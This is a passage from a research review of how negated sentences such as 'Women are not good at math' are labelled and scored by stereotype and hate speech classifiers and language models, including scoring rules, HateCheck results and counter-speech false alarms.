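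Holmes and colleagues also measured how well people detect such implications. They described a journalist who believed that one of two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, was better at running, and asked which "just as good as" sentence the journalist would choose. Participants who did well on questions like this were more likely to favour the reference group in the math task. The effect also appeared for groups without a math stereotype. Of the participants who read that children from Wyoming do as well as children from Montana, 65% thought the Montanans were better at math, compared with 43% of those who read the reverse. The implication therefore comes from the grammar, but readers who recognise a stereotype in it have a reason to reject it.

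### The case for denying stereotypes

A denial can weaken a stereotype, at least long enough to affect the answer to a question, provided that it doesn't make one group the standard for the other. In Chestnut and Markman's own table, summaries that put both genders in the subject position, as in "girls and boys do equally well", cut the share favouring boys from 67% to just over half.

Research on counter-stereotypes, which are replies that challenge a stereotype, asks which kinds of denial people find persuasive. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023) includes five sample replies to "Women are shallow". All of them call the stereotype inaccurate and then give a reason:

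- many men are shallow too
- many women are intelligent and profound
- there are women philosophers, scientists and writers
- a history of sexism has kept the stereotype alive
- women, like every group, have all sorts of personalities.

The last strategy, called broadening universals, has been rated highly. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes a study in which annotators compared six strategies and consistently ranked it the most convincing, ahead of naming other qualities of the group and giving counter-examples. In another study, participants rated it and a general appeal for tolerance highest.

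Fraser and colleagues reached a different result in 2023. They identified 11 strategies for countering stereotypes in the literature and used the language model GPT-3.5 to write examples. Their annotators preferred replies that denounced the stereotype, warned of its consequences or showed empathy. However, *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024) points out that there were only four annotators, all women. It also notes that annotators in an earlier study disliked direct counter-evidence, partly because the generated text contained many false or subjective examples. That reason doesn't apply to accurate evidence.

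These are mostly ratings of how convincing a reply seems, and a reply can seem convincing without changing anyone's mind. Ratings could also miss the problem that Chestnut and Markman found. In their third experiment, 384 adults judged whether a single sentence was biased against the gender it mentioned first, on a scale from −100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). Sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math" averaged −44, so people generally saw them as fair. "Girls do not do as well as boys at math" and its reverse averaged 55.

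Context probably matters as well. A reply denying "Women are shallow" reaches readers who have just seen the stereotype, so repeating it tells them little new. An unprompted "Women are not shallow" might introduce the idea to someone who wasn't thinking about it. The case for denial is therefore strongest in arguments where someone else has already stated the stereotype, which is where moderators most often see denials.

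### Do language models have a negation bias?

In *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models*, Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem (2025) tested eight models on negated and affirmative versions of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a sentence better. Decoder models, which predict each word from the words before it and include most chatbots, showed the human negation bias. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of it in encoder models, which read the whole sentence at once. BERT, the model behind many text classifiers, is an encoder.

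These results don't show how often a chatbot would use "not violent" rather than "peaceful" in its own answers, because perplexity measures how a model responds to sentences researchers wrote. A direct test would be to have models describe people who defy stereotypes and then count the negations in those descriptions, as the 2010 study did with human participants.

A model can also associate a group with a topic without favouring one claim about it. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B assigns to different endings after "Girls" and "Boys". The model gave both of these endings a higher average log-probability per token after "Girls" than after "Boys": −2.82 against −3.15 for "are good at math", and −2.78 against −3.26 for "are bad at math". The first comparison alone would look like a bias in favour of girls.

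Stepanova and colleagues found this kind of contradiction for 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested across models and languages. Subtracting one gap from the other (−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15) leaves a small association between boys and being good at math. We can tell little from the raw preference for "girls" about which claim the model favours, just as we can't tell from the words "girls" and "bad at math" whether a writer is asserting the stereotype or rejecting it.

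### One label or two?

Existing labelling schemes treat denials differently because they test for different things. *BiasGuard* (2025), a tool for detecting bias in language model output, has an explicit rule for sentences such as "Not all X are Y". Under its instructions, a denial can be a rebuttal or a defence, but a text that denies a stereotype counts as unbiased. *Evaluating Nuanced Bias in Large Language Model Free Response Answers* (2024) has a category called "implied bias", which can cover an answer that discusses the stereotyped person even if it adds that we shouldn't think this way. A text with such a disclaimer could therefore be labelled unbiased under the first scheme and biased under the second.

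Two separate labels would remove the conflict. One would record what the sentence asserts, following the two-step rule, and the other would record any stereotype a reader might infer from it.

| Sentence | Label for what it asserts | What a reader might also infer |
|---|---|---|
| Women are not good at math | Stereotype | Someone expected women to be good at math |
| Muslims are not violent | Anti-stereotype (disputed) | Someone expects Muslims to be violent |
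| Not all Muslims are violent | Neutral (disputed) | Many Muslims are violent |
| Girls are as good as boys at math | Anti-stereotype | Boys set the standard |

If sentences had both labels, a moderator could use the first and a researcher studying how stereotypes circulate could use the second. Social Bias Frames is a partial precedent. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) describes it as a collection of offensive texts annotated with the stereotypes they imply. But a denial may not be offensive, so such a collection is a poor place to look for examples of denials.

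The main drawback is likely to be lower agreement between annotators. This problem already arose with denials under the Spanish criteria. In Chestnut and Markman's third experiment, ratings also varied more for sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys" than for "girls and boys do equally well", with standard deviations of about 68 and 51 points (calculated from the reported standard errors). Holmes and colleagues' participants gave the expected answer to 76% of the questions about implications, where guessing would give 50%, even though the researchers had told them that the journalist believed the stereotype.

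More annotators wouldn't fully solve this, because people tend to call "girls do just as well as boys" unbiased when asked directly. A large panel could agree that the sentence conveys no stereotype and miss its effect on readers. Measuring that effect requires an experiment comparing what people believe after reading different wordings, which would be far too slow for thousands of training sentences.

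Rare labels are also hard to evaluate. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) splits the judgment into separate linguistic features. Llama-3.3-70B was 94.5% accurate at judging whether a sentence contains a term for a social category, but its F1 score on the answer "no" was zero. It was less accurate (86.8%) at judging whether the sentence refers to a specific or a generic target, but its F1 was about 0.9 for both answers. A label for implied stereotypes could have the same problem as the category feature if few sentences in the dataset are denials.

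Annotators could more easily answer a narrower second question, which is whether the sentence mentions a common stereotype without asserting it. They could mark "Muslims are not violent" and "Not all Muslims are violent" without guessing how readers will react. They would miss "girls are as good as boys at math", which never states the belief that boys are better, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a label they can apply consistently.

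## How should a negated attribute be scored?

"Women are not good at math" and "Women are hopeless at math" get the same label, although "hopeless" is much harsher than "not good". A numerical score can show the difference, but it needs a rule for how much "not" changes an attribute's score. Sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is, has two classic rules. Neither fits human ratings well, and one can score a sentence about women as a stereotype while the other scores it as an anti-stereotype.

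### Reversal and shift

Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, describe both rules. Their program, SO-CAL, rates reviews with dictionaries that give each word a score $s$ from −5 to +5. "Good" has a score of +3, "excellent" +5 and "sleazy" −3. Under the reversal rule, "not" changes the sign:

$$s_{\text{not}} = -s$$

Under the shift rule, "not" moves the score a fixed distance $b$ towards the opposite pole:

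$$s_{\text{not}} = s - \operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot b$$

SO-CAL shifts a negated word's score by 4 toward the opposite polarity. Reversing the sign instead would give "not excellent" a score of −5, the same as "atrocious". Taboada and colleagues object that "not excellent" is far milder than that, and seems more positive than "not good". The shift gives "not excellent" +1, "not good" −1, and "not acceptable" −3, because "acceptable" is only +1. This makes sense, since something that isn't acceptable fails a low standard, while something that isn't excellent may still be good.

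The choice of rule made almost no difference when Taboada and colleagues tested SO-CAL on 5,100 reviews. SO-CAL classified 78.74% correctly as positive or negative with the shift rule and 78.37% with reversal, a gap of about 19 reviews that was not statistically significant. But this is a weak test of the rules, because a review contains many words and a wrong score for one negated phrase will rarely change the overall classification.

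### What human ratings show

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, tested the rules on single phrases. They took 2,261 negated phrases from a collection of movie reviews in which people had rated each phrase both with and without its negating word. They fitted their models on 1,845 of them and measured how far the predictions were from the human ratings on the other 416.

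| Method | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.2796 |
| Reversal | 0.1480 |
| Shift by one fixed distance | 0.1452 |
| Different shifts for positive and negative phrases | 0.1417 |
| A different shift for each negating word | 0.1415 |
| A different shift for each combination of the two | 0.1387 |
| Neural network that reads the phrase | 0.1097 |
| Similar network that also gets the human rating of the phrase without "not" | 0.1062 |

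On a scale as wide as SO-CAL's, reversal would be off by 1.48 points on average and the simple shift by 1.45. The networks did much better because their input included the words, not only a score. Some of their advantage may come from recognising repeated phrases. When Zhu and colleagues let the best shift rule reuse earlier ratings for repeated negated phrases, its error fell to 0.1222.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected ratings differently, by showing people four words or short phrases at a time and asking which was most positive and which was most negative. A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so it runs from −1 to +1.

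On this scale, negation lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Multiplied by five to match SO-CAL's range, these are shifts of about 4.6 and 4.0 points. SO-CAL's shift of 4 therefore looks reasonable as an average, though the comparison is rough because the two scales were built differently. The smaller shift for negative words also suggests that "not bad" is closer to "bad" than "not good" is to "good".

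Scores for individual phrases vary widely around the averages. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar scores of 0.598, 0.556 and 0.486, so either rule would predict similar scores after "never". But "never easy" scored −0.112, "never good" −0.542 and "never better" +0.666, presumably because people read "never better" as "better than ever". No rule that uses only the original word's score can produce such a spread.

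Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that negation shifts the scores of strong words more than those of weak ones, which contradicts a fixed shift. The scores of strong words still shift less than reversal predicts. A human score for "not excellent" would therefore probably fall between −5 (reversal) and +1 (SO-CAL).

People may also hear polite understatement in a weak negation. "Not very" lowered the scores of positive words about as much as plain "not" did (0.961 versus 0.959), although "not very good" is literally the milder criticism. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the two on different sets of words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

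### Scoring "not good at math"

A sentiment score shows how favourable an attribute is, but a stereotype score also has to take account of what society expects. One simple way is to multiply the attribute's score by a direction $e$:

$$\text{stereotype score} = e(T, C, I) \cdot s(A')$$

As before, $A'$ is the attribute after negation, $T$ is the target group, $C$ is the community and $I$ is the period. The direction is +1 if the community expects the group to be good at something and −1 if it expects the group to be bad at it. For women and math in the United States, it is −1. A positive result means the sentence states a stereotype, and a negative result means it states an anti-stereotype.

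The attribute scores in this example are invented. Suppose that "good at math" is +3, "excellent at math" is +5 and "bad at math" is −3. "Women are good at math" then has a stereotype score of −3, which correctly makes it an anti-stereotype. The negated sentences come out as follows:

| Sentence | Attribute after reversal | Stereotype score | Attribute after a shift of 4 | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
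| Women are not good at math | −3 | +3 (stereotype) | −1 | +1 (stereotype) |
| Women are not excellent at math | −5 | +5 (stereotype) | +1 | −1 (anti-stereotype) |
| Women are not bad at math | +3 | −3 (anti-stereotype) | +1 | −1 (anti-stereotype) |

Under both rules, "Women are not good at math" is a stereotype, while "Asians are not good at math" would be an anti-stereotype because the direction for Asians is +1.

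Reversing a negated attribute's score can rank stereotypes in the wrong order of strength. It makes "not excellent" a stronger stereotype than "not good", but "not excellent" is the weaker claim, because anyone who isn't good at math isn't excellent at it either.

The shift rule gets this order right, but it gives "Women are not excellent at math" and "Women are not bad at math" the same score. Only the second contradicts the stereotype. Someone who thinks women are weak at math would agree that they aren't excellent at it. "Not excellent" is compatible with being good, average or hopeless, but under the shift rule it means "slightly good", which nothing in the sentence supports. A score slightly above zero would fit "not excellent" better, or zero if the claim is too weak to count as an overgeneralization.

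The constant also matters more here than in reviews. With a shift of 4, any attribute that scores above 4 stays positive after "not", so "Women are not excellent at math" scores +1 and doesn't count as a stereotype. A shift of 6 would lower that score to −1 and make the sentence a stereotype, but it would also lower "not acceptable" to −5. If a developer borrowed the constant from product reviews, a number chosen for reviews would determine which sentences about women count as stereotypes.

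Neither rule deals with the scope of the negation. SO-CAL searches backwards from an adjective for a negating word, and Taboada and colleagues describe two versions of this search. In "Not all women are good at math", the version that searches the whole clause would find "not" and score the attribute at −1, making the sentence a stereotype. The more cautious version would probably stop at "women" and leave the attribute at +3, making the sentence an anti-stereotype. The two-step rule for labels makes it neutral.

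The direction $e$ can be zero if a community has no expectation about bartenders and chess, so "Bartenders are not good at chess" gets a score of zero however strong the attribute is.

### Warmth and competence

Much of the research on scoring stereotypes uses the Stereotype Content Model from social psychology. This model holds that people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether the group seems friendly and honest) and competence (whether it seems able to carry out its intentions). Being good at math is part of competence.

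Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, built a program that places words on these two axes. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar lists. To find the competence axis, they averaged the embeddings of words such as "smart" and "able", and did the same for words such as "stupid" and "incapable". The axis runs from one average to the other:

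$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} \mathbf{w}_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} \mathbf{w}_j^{-}$$

They built the warmth axis the same way and projected other words onto the two axes. The best embeddings put about 85% of 3,159 test words on the correct side.

Fraser and colleagues' program ignores negation. They took the stereotype and anti-stereotype words from StereoSet and discarded the surrounding sentences, so a "not" outside those words never reached the program. It would score "good" in "not good at math" the same as "good" anywhere else.

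Their results also show why changing the sign isn't enough to produce an anti-stereotype. The anti-stereotype was a direct antonym of the stereotype in only 23.4% of 895 word pairs that annotators wrote for StereoSet. One annotator gave "aggressive" as the stereotype of Hispanic people and "hygienic" as the anti-stereotype.

Some words also affect both warmth and competence. Fraser and colleagues suspect that Arabs scored higher on competence than surveys suggest because words such as "violent" imply an ability to act. If so, reversing both scores for "not violent" would rate a group as warmer but less competent, which is unlikely to be what the speaker means.

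*Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022) extends the same researchers' work from words to whole sentences and tests negation directly. It builds the axes from sentences such as "These people are always friendly" and then scores sentences such as "These people are never friendly", which should get the opposite label. The chosen version, based on a RoBERTa language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, labelled 95.8% of the negated sentences correctly.

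A simpler version that averaged the embeddings of the separate words got only 7.7% to 19.9% right, depending on the settings. In every setting, its accuracies on "always" and "never" sentences add up to exactly 100%, as would happen if replacing "always" with "never" did not change its answer for any adjective.

The 95.8% result shows that a sentence model can detect negation in a simple template, but not that it scores negated attributes correctly. The test checked only the sign of each score and assumed that negation reverses it. "Brilliant" is one of the adjectives, so the test counts "These people are never brilliant" as incompetent and would mark a program wrong for scoring it as slightly competent. Fraser and colleagues compared the size of the program's scores with human ratings only for "always" sentences, where the correlations were about 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence.

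A sentence's position on the two axes also doesn't determine whether it expresses a stereotype. In tests on real text, Fraser and colleagues removed or masked the group's name so that the language model's own biases wouldn't affect the result. "Women are not good at math" and "Asians are not good at math" then get the same competence score, although the first is a stereotype and the second an anti-stereotype. The direction $e$ therefore has to come from a source other than these scores.

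Devinney (2025) objects in *Power(ful) Associations* that warmth and competence describe a stereotype's content but ignore the power relations behind it. StereoSet treats "determined" as an anti-stereotype for girls, and the word would presumably score high on competence. Devinney argues that it can also imply that girls need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. A better rule for "not" would not solve this problem, since the sentence that implies the stereotype contains no negation.

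Human ratings of competence in real sentences are also less reliable than ratings of warmth. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had people rate 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a social media post and a target, on scales from −3 to +3. Of these pairs, 313 were about women. The paper splits warmth into trust and sociability. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence.

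None of the tested models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched the exact human rating more than half the time on any scale. The best model for competence matched it 36% of the time and was within one point 86% of the time. The main results don't separate negated sentences from the rest, so they can't show whether "not" caused any of the errors.

### Scores from comparisons and linguistic indicators

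*Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024) scores how stereotypical a whole sentence is instead of using the axes, partly because the labels in older datasets can hide differences in strength. For example, CrowS-Pairs labels "A black man got suspended for fighting" as an anti-stereotype only because the sentence paired with it has "arrested" instead of "suspended". Liu points out that the sentence still expresses a stereotype, and more clearly than some sentences labeled as stereotypes.

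Annotators saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and the least stereotypical. Liu turned 8,799 such comparisons into scores from −1 to +1 for 2,976 sentences and trained language models to predict the scores. The best model's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.81.

Liu gives no rule for negation, so a model has to learn the effect of "not" from whatever negated sentences are in the data. The scale makes this harder because −1 means little or no stereotype, rather than an anti-stereotype. "Women are good at math", "Not all women are good at math" and a plain fact about women could all score near −1. A high score for "Women are not good at math" would be informative, but a low score for "Muslims are not violent" wouldn't show whether the model had treated it as a denial or as an anti-stereotype. Asking annotators which sentence best fits social expectations and which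 most contradicts them would make both ends of the scale meaningful.

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* uses a language model to identify separate features of a sentence, called indicators, and combines them into one score. One indicator is whether the sentence describes a lasting trait or a single event. The researchers fitted the indicators' weights to Liu's human scores.

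The scheme has no indicator for negation bias, the tendency to describe unexpected behaviour with "not", because its designers wanted indicators that require as little interpretation as possible. It also has no step for reversing or shifting an attribute. In their main example, "Women can't drive in the rain", they treat the whole phrase "can't drive in the rain", including the negation, as the content of the stereotype.

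"Women are not good at math" repeats a stereotype and "Women are good at math" defies it, but both name the same category, refer to women in general and describe a lasting trait. Most of their indicators would match, so their scores could be close. The score mainly measures how strongly a sentence generalizes, and would need to be combined with a label for what the sentence claims.

A classifier's probability is not a substitute for any of these scores. If a classifier gave a stereotype probability of 0.9 to "Women are not good at math" and 0.6 to "Women are hopeless at math", it would be more confident in the label for the first sentence, but that would not make "not good" the harsher claim. Shapley values have a similar limit, since they measure how much each word influences the classifier's output rather than what the word means.

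## How often do classifiers get negated sentences wrong?

The most direct evidence about stereotype classifiers comes from one sentence, "Not all Muslims are violent", which Shejole and Bhattacharyya gave to three classifiers. The ones trained on MGSD and EMGSD labelled it a stereotype, while the one trained on StereoDetect labelled it neutral, which Shejole and Bhattacharyya regard as correct.

The two wrong answers may have little to do with "not". The same two classifiers also labelled two sentences without negation, "Humans eat food" and "Man went to the mosque", as stereotypes. The right answer is also weak evidence about how classifiers handle negation, because a classifier could choose "neutral" without working out what "not all" applies to. A better test would have included "All Muslims are violent" and "Muslims are not violent" as well, to see whether the label changed. Only one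 of the comparison's seven sentences was negated.

### Scores on StereoDetect

StereoDetect's test set is much larger, with 1,850 sentences, including 408 anti-stereotypes and 376 stereotypes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya fine-tuned some models on the dataset's training sentences and gave others only a prompt defining the five labels.

| Model | Method | F1 on stereotypes | F1 on anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
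| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuned | 0.9036 | 0.8975 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.8974 | 0.8925 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 0.8056 | 0.8384 |
| GPT-4o | Definitions only | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Definitions only | 0.5548 | 0.4434 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Definitions only | 0.5458 | 0.2227 |
| Mistral-7B | Definitions only | 0.2536 | 0.0146 |

Mistral scored 0.0146, so it almost never recognised an anti-stereotype. It would get that score, for example, by finding three of the 408 and never giving the label to any other sentence. GPT-4o did worse when the prompt included six examples (0.47) or asked it to reason step by step (0.43). All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the prompted scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

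Shejole and Bhattacharyya report no separate score for negated sentences, so their figures give only an upper limit on how many the classifier got wrong. If the fine-tuned Gemma's precision and recall on anti-stereotypes are about equal, it missed roughly 42 of the 408 anti-stereotypes in the test set. Those 42 could include all of the negated ones or none. They write that this model handles negation effectively, but they base this on a SHAP analysis rather than an accuracy figure.

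The best scores also depend on whose labels count as correct. On StereoDetect's test set, the MGSD and EMGSD classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.43 and 0.50 on stereotypes. But when Shejole and Bhattacharyya ran their own model on MGSD's test set, with the labels merged into "bias" and "neutral", its weighted average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the classifier trained on MGSD. Each classifier did far better on the dataset it was trained on. Shejole and Bhattacharyya blame their model's lower score on nonsense sentences in MGSD, such as "He is a magazine."

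The fine-tuned Gemma was also weakest on gender, the subject of "Women are not good at math." Its F1 on anti-stereotypes was 0.84 for gender, compared with 0.91 for race and 1.0 for sexual orientation. The perfect score may reflect the affirming tone of GPT-4o's anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, since a classifier could often tell them from stereotypes by tone alone.

The prompted models most often confused anti-stereotypes with stereotypes or with neutral statements about a group. One of these errors involves a negation. Llama-3.1-8B labelled "Males are weak and can't pick anything up" a stereotype, and its explanation described this as a common belief about males in society. The explanation repeats the whole phrase, including "can't", so the error seems to come from a wrong assumption about what Americans believe rather than from a missed negation.

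Mistral-7B made a different mistake with "Historians are athletic". It chose "neutral" and explained that some historians may take part in athletics, which treats a claim about historians in general as a claim about some of them. A model that does this would struggle to distinguish "Muslims are not violent" from "Not all Muslims are violent". These explanations are only suggestive, because a model can give a reason that played no part in its answer.

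### Negation in hate speech tests

Researchers have tested negation more systematically in hate speech detection. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 separate skills, which they chose partly by interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They made most of the cases from templates by filling in one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Two of the tests concern negation:

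- 140 cases express hate by negating a positive statement, such as one declaring that a group's lives "do not matter".
- 133 cases negate a hateful statement and are not hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

A classifier that ignores "not" will miss the stereotype in a sentence like "Women are not good at math", because without the negation the sentence is favourable to the group. It will also wrongly flag denials such as "Not all Muslims are violent", where the harmful words are present but the speaker rejects them.

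Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial moderation tools. The last column below shows the average of the two accuracies.

| Model | Negated positive statement (hateful) | Negated hateful statement (not hateful) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller tweet collection | 85.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% |
| BERT, larger tweet collection | 60.7% | 12.0% | 36.4% |
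| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 96.4% | 3.8% | 50.1% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 2.9% | 96.2% | 49.6% |

A classifier that flagged every sentence would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. One that flagged nothing or guessed at random would also average 50%, and none of the four models did meaningfully better. Perspective scored 96.4% on the first test, but it also flagged 128 of the 133 harmless sentences in the second. SiftNinja caught only 9% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck, so its high score on the negated hateful statements in the second test mostly reflects how rarely it flagged anything.

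The second BERT model did worse than chance, flagging 88% of the harmless sentences but only 61% of the hateful ones. One would expect this if the model relied on words such as "die" and did not account for the "no" in front of them.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. Both BERT models had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on tweets held back from their training data, close to the best results at the time. But HateCheck's negation tests contain few different sentences. Their 140 and 133 cases come from only 20 and 19 templates, each repeated for seven groups, so one awkward template can move a score by about five percentage points.

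### How later classifiers did

These results are dated, but the problem lasted for some years. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages and ran them on XLM-T, a multilingual model that they fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data. Its accuracy on negated hateful statements ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. The average of this and its accuracy on negated positive statements was between 49% and 58% in every language, again close to chance. Fine-tuning in a language didn't solve the problem, since the model got only 19.3% of the negated hateful statements right in Portuguese and 33.6% in Italian.

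Large language models brought a clear improvement, at least in English. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer. In English, it correctly labeled all the negated positive statements as hateful and 91.0% of the negated hateful statements as not hateful. Its accuracy on negated hateful statements was 100% in Portuguese, but only 40.7% in Arabic and 33.6% in Hindi.

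Other language models were less reliable even in English. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for three models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 got 36.95% of the negated hateful statements wrong, and Flan-T5 got 21.95%. Mistral's error rate was below 24%, since this test isn't among its twelve weakest. Llama-3's rate is far better than Perspective's 96% five years earlier, but a moderator using it would still see false alarms on more than a third of such sentences.

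HateCheck's templates may also make negation look easier than it is. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, had GPT-3.5 write more varied test cases and used a second model to filter out unsuitable ones. They tested HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained for abusive language. On three of the hateful tests, including negated positive statements, its accuracy was up to 30 points lower on the new cases than on HateCheck's.

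HateBERT missed the sentence "disabled people are never capable of achieving success." This is closer to "Women are not good at math" than anything quoted from HateCheck, because it denies that a group has an ability and contains no insult or threat. But some of HateBERT's apparent errors may come from bad test cases. When people rated a sample of the generated sentences, their judgments of whether a sentence was hateful matched the intended label 92.65% of the time.

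The newest results are much better overall. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Perspective, the best model in the 2020 tests, would score about 0.69 on the same measure.

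Wang and Song's main results don't include a separate score for negation, and the overall scores don't show how many errors involved it. Even DeepSeek's 0.966 could mean about 79 errors among the 1,165 non-hateful cases, only 133 of which are negated hateful statements. Of the 26 cases that all four models got wrong, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." At most two were therefore negated sentences, though individual models could still have made more errors of this kind.

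### Replies that quote a stereotype to reject it

Classifiers have had more lasting trouble with counter-speech, or replies that oppose hateful speech. A reply often has to repeat a claim to reject it, with or without the word "not". HateCheck has 173 cases that quote hate and denounce it, and 141 that refer to it more directly, such as a demand that someone stop calling a group disgusting. None is hateful, and the table shows how often each model wrongly flagged them.

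| Model | Year of the study | Quotes the hate | Refers to the hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller tweet collection | 2020 | 73.4% | 70.9% |
| BERT, larger tweet collection | 2020 | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Perspective | 2020 | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| SiftNinja | 2020 | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 59.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3 | 2025 | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Mistral | 2025 | 76.6% | 42.1% |
| Flan-T5 | 2025 | 84.8% | 68.9% |
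| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 15.6% | Not given separately |

GPT-3.5 mislabeled only 9% of the negated hateful statements, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", but 59% of the quotations, in which a sentence condemns someone else's words. A classifier that scores well on plain negation may therefore still mislabel denials in an argument.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations, at similar rates for all the groups. According to Wang and Song, its explanations correctly described the text as a quotation but still treated the derogatory phrase as objectionable. The errors seem to come from a stricter rule about repeating such phrases, which a more explicit instruction might change.

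Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested NLP systems on more natural replies, which human experts wrote in response to hateful statements, in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They distinguish using words to make a claim from mentioning them to discuss that claim. One of their examples begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", which mentions a stereotype without endorsing it.

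GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of these replies and GPT-3.5 flagged 11.1%. Perspective's "identity attack" score flagged 21.1%, and a version of HateBERT trained on implicit hate flagged 24.4%. Perspective's "insult" score flagged only 4.4%, but it also missed 61% of the hateful statements, so its low false alarm rate, like SiftNinja's, may just reflect how little it flags.

These rates are far below those for HateCheck's quotations, even for the same GPT-3.5 family of models. The wording probably explains much of the gap. The HateCheck cases reproduce an entire hateful statement, whereas in Gligorić and colleagues' data, which also covers misinformation, the longest run of words a reply shared with the original statement averaged only 3.44 words. In the same data, GPT-4 flagged two of the seven replies to hate that used quotation marks (28.6%) and 7.2% of those that didn't, but with only seven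 replies in the first group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The error rate also varied by the group being defended. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people, 4.8% of those defending Muslims and 1.2% of those defending women.

Gligorić and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the model. They added to the prompt an explanation of the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%.

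Commercial tools still had this weakness in 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes an audit that sent more than five million queries to five moderation services. The services flagged too much counter-speech, but they also missed too much implicit hate, which uses coded messages instead of naming a group. They often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. A service that does this could flag a sentence that denies a stereotype because the sentence names a group, whether or not the service processes the "not" correctly.

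### How far the results carry over to stereotypes

A failure on these tests is more informative about a stereotype classifier than a success. A model that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has trouble with a simple negation, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on "Not all Muslims are violent" unless its training on stereotypes fixes the problem. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

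In HateCheck, the correct label for a template is the same for every group. "No ___ deserves to die" is non-hateful whether the blank contains "woman", "Muslim" or "immigrant", but the correct label for "___ are not good at math" depends on the group. A classifier could therefore get every negated sentence in HateCheck right and still label "Women are not good at math" an anti-stereotype, because HateCheck tests whether a classifier handles negation correctly, not whether it can identify claims that match common beliefs.

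Errors related to the group are also harder to spot in stereotype tests. Wang and Song found that Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. It tended to treat hostility towards women as personal dislike, and a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. Wang and Song could identify these errors because the statements should have got the same label whichever group they mentioned. In a stereotype test, the correct label might be different for women, so researchers would first have to establish it for each group.

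HateCheck also differs in leaving out sentences on which people disagree. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the original sentences, and Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with other sentences from the same templates. Such a filter might remove "Muslims are not violent" because it has two readings. Error rates on ambiguous sentences like this could be higher, and some of the errors would be disagreements about the label.

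The counter-speech results are probably the most relevant to stereotype classification, because many of the replies reject stereotypes. But those classifiers were detecting hate speech. A hate speech classifier might label both "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" and "Jews are good with money" as not hateful, while a stereotype classifier would have to label only the second as a stereotype.

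## Why do classifiers misread negation, and does different training data help?

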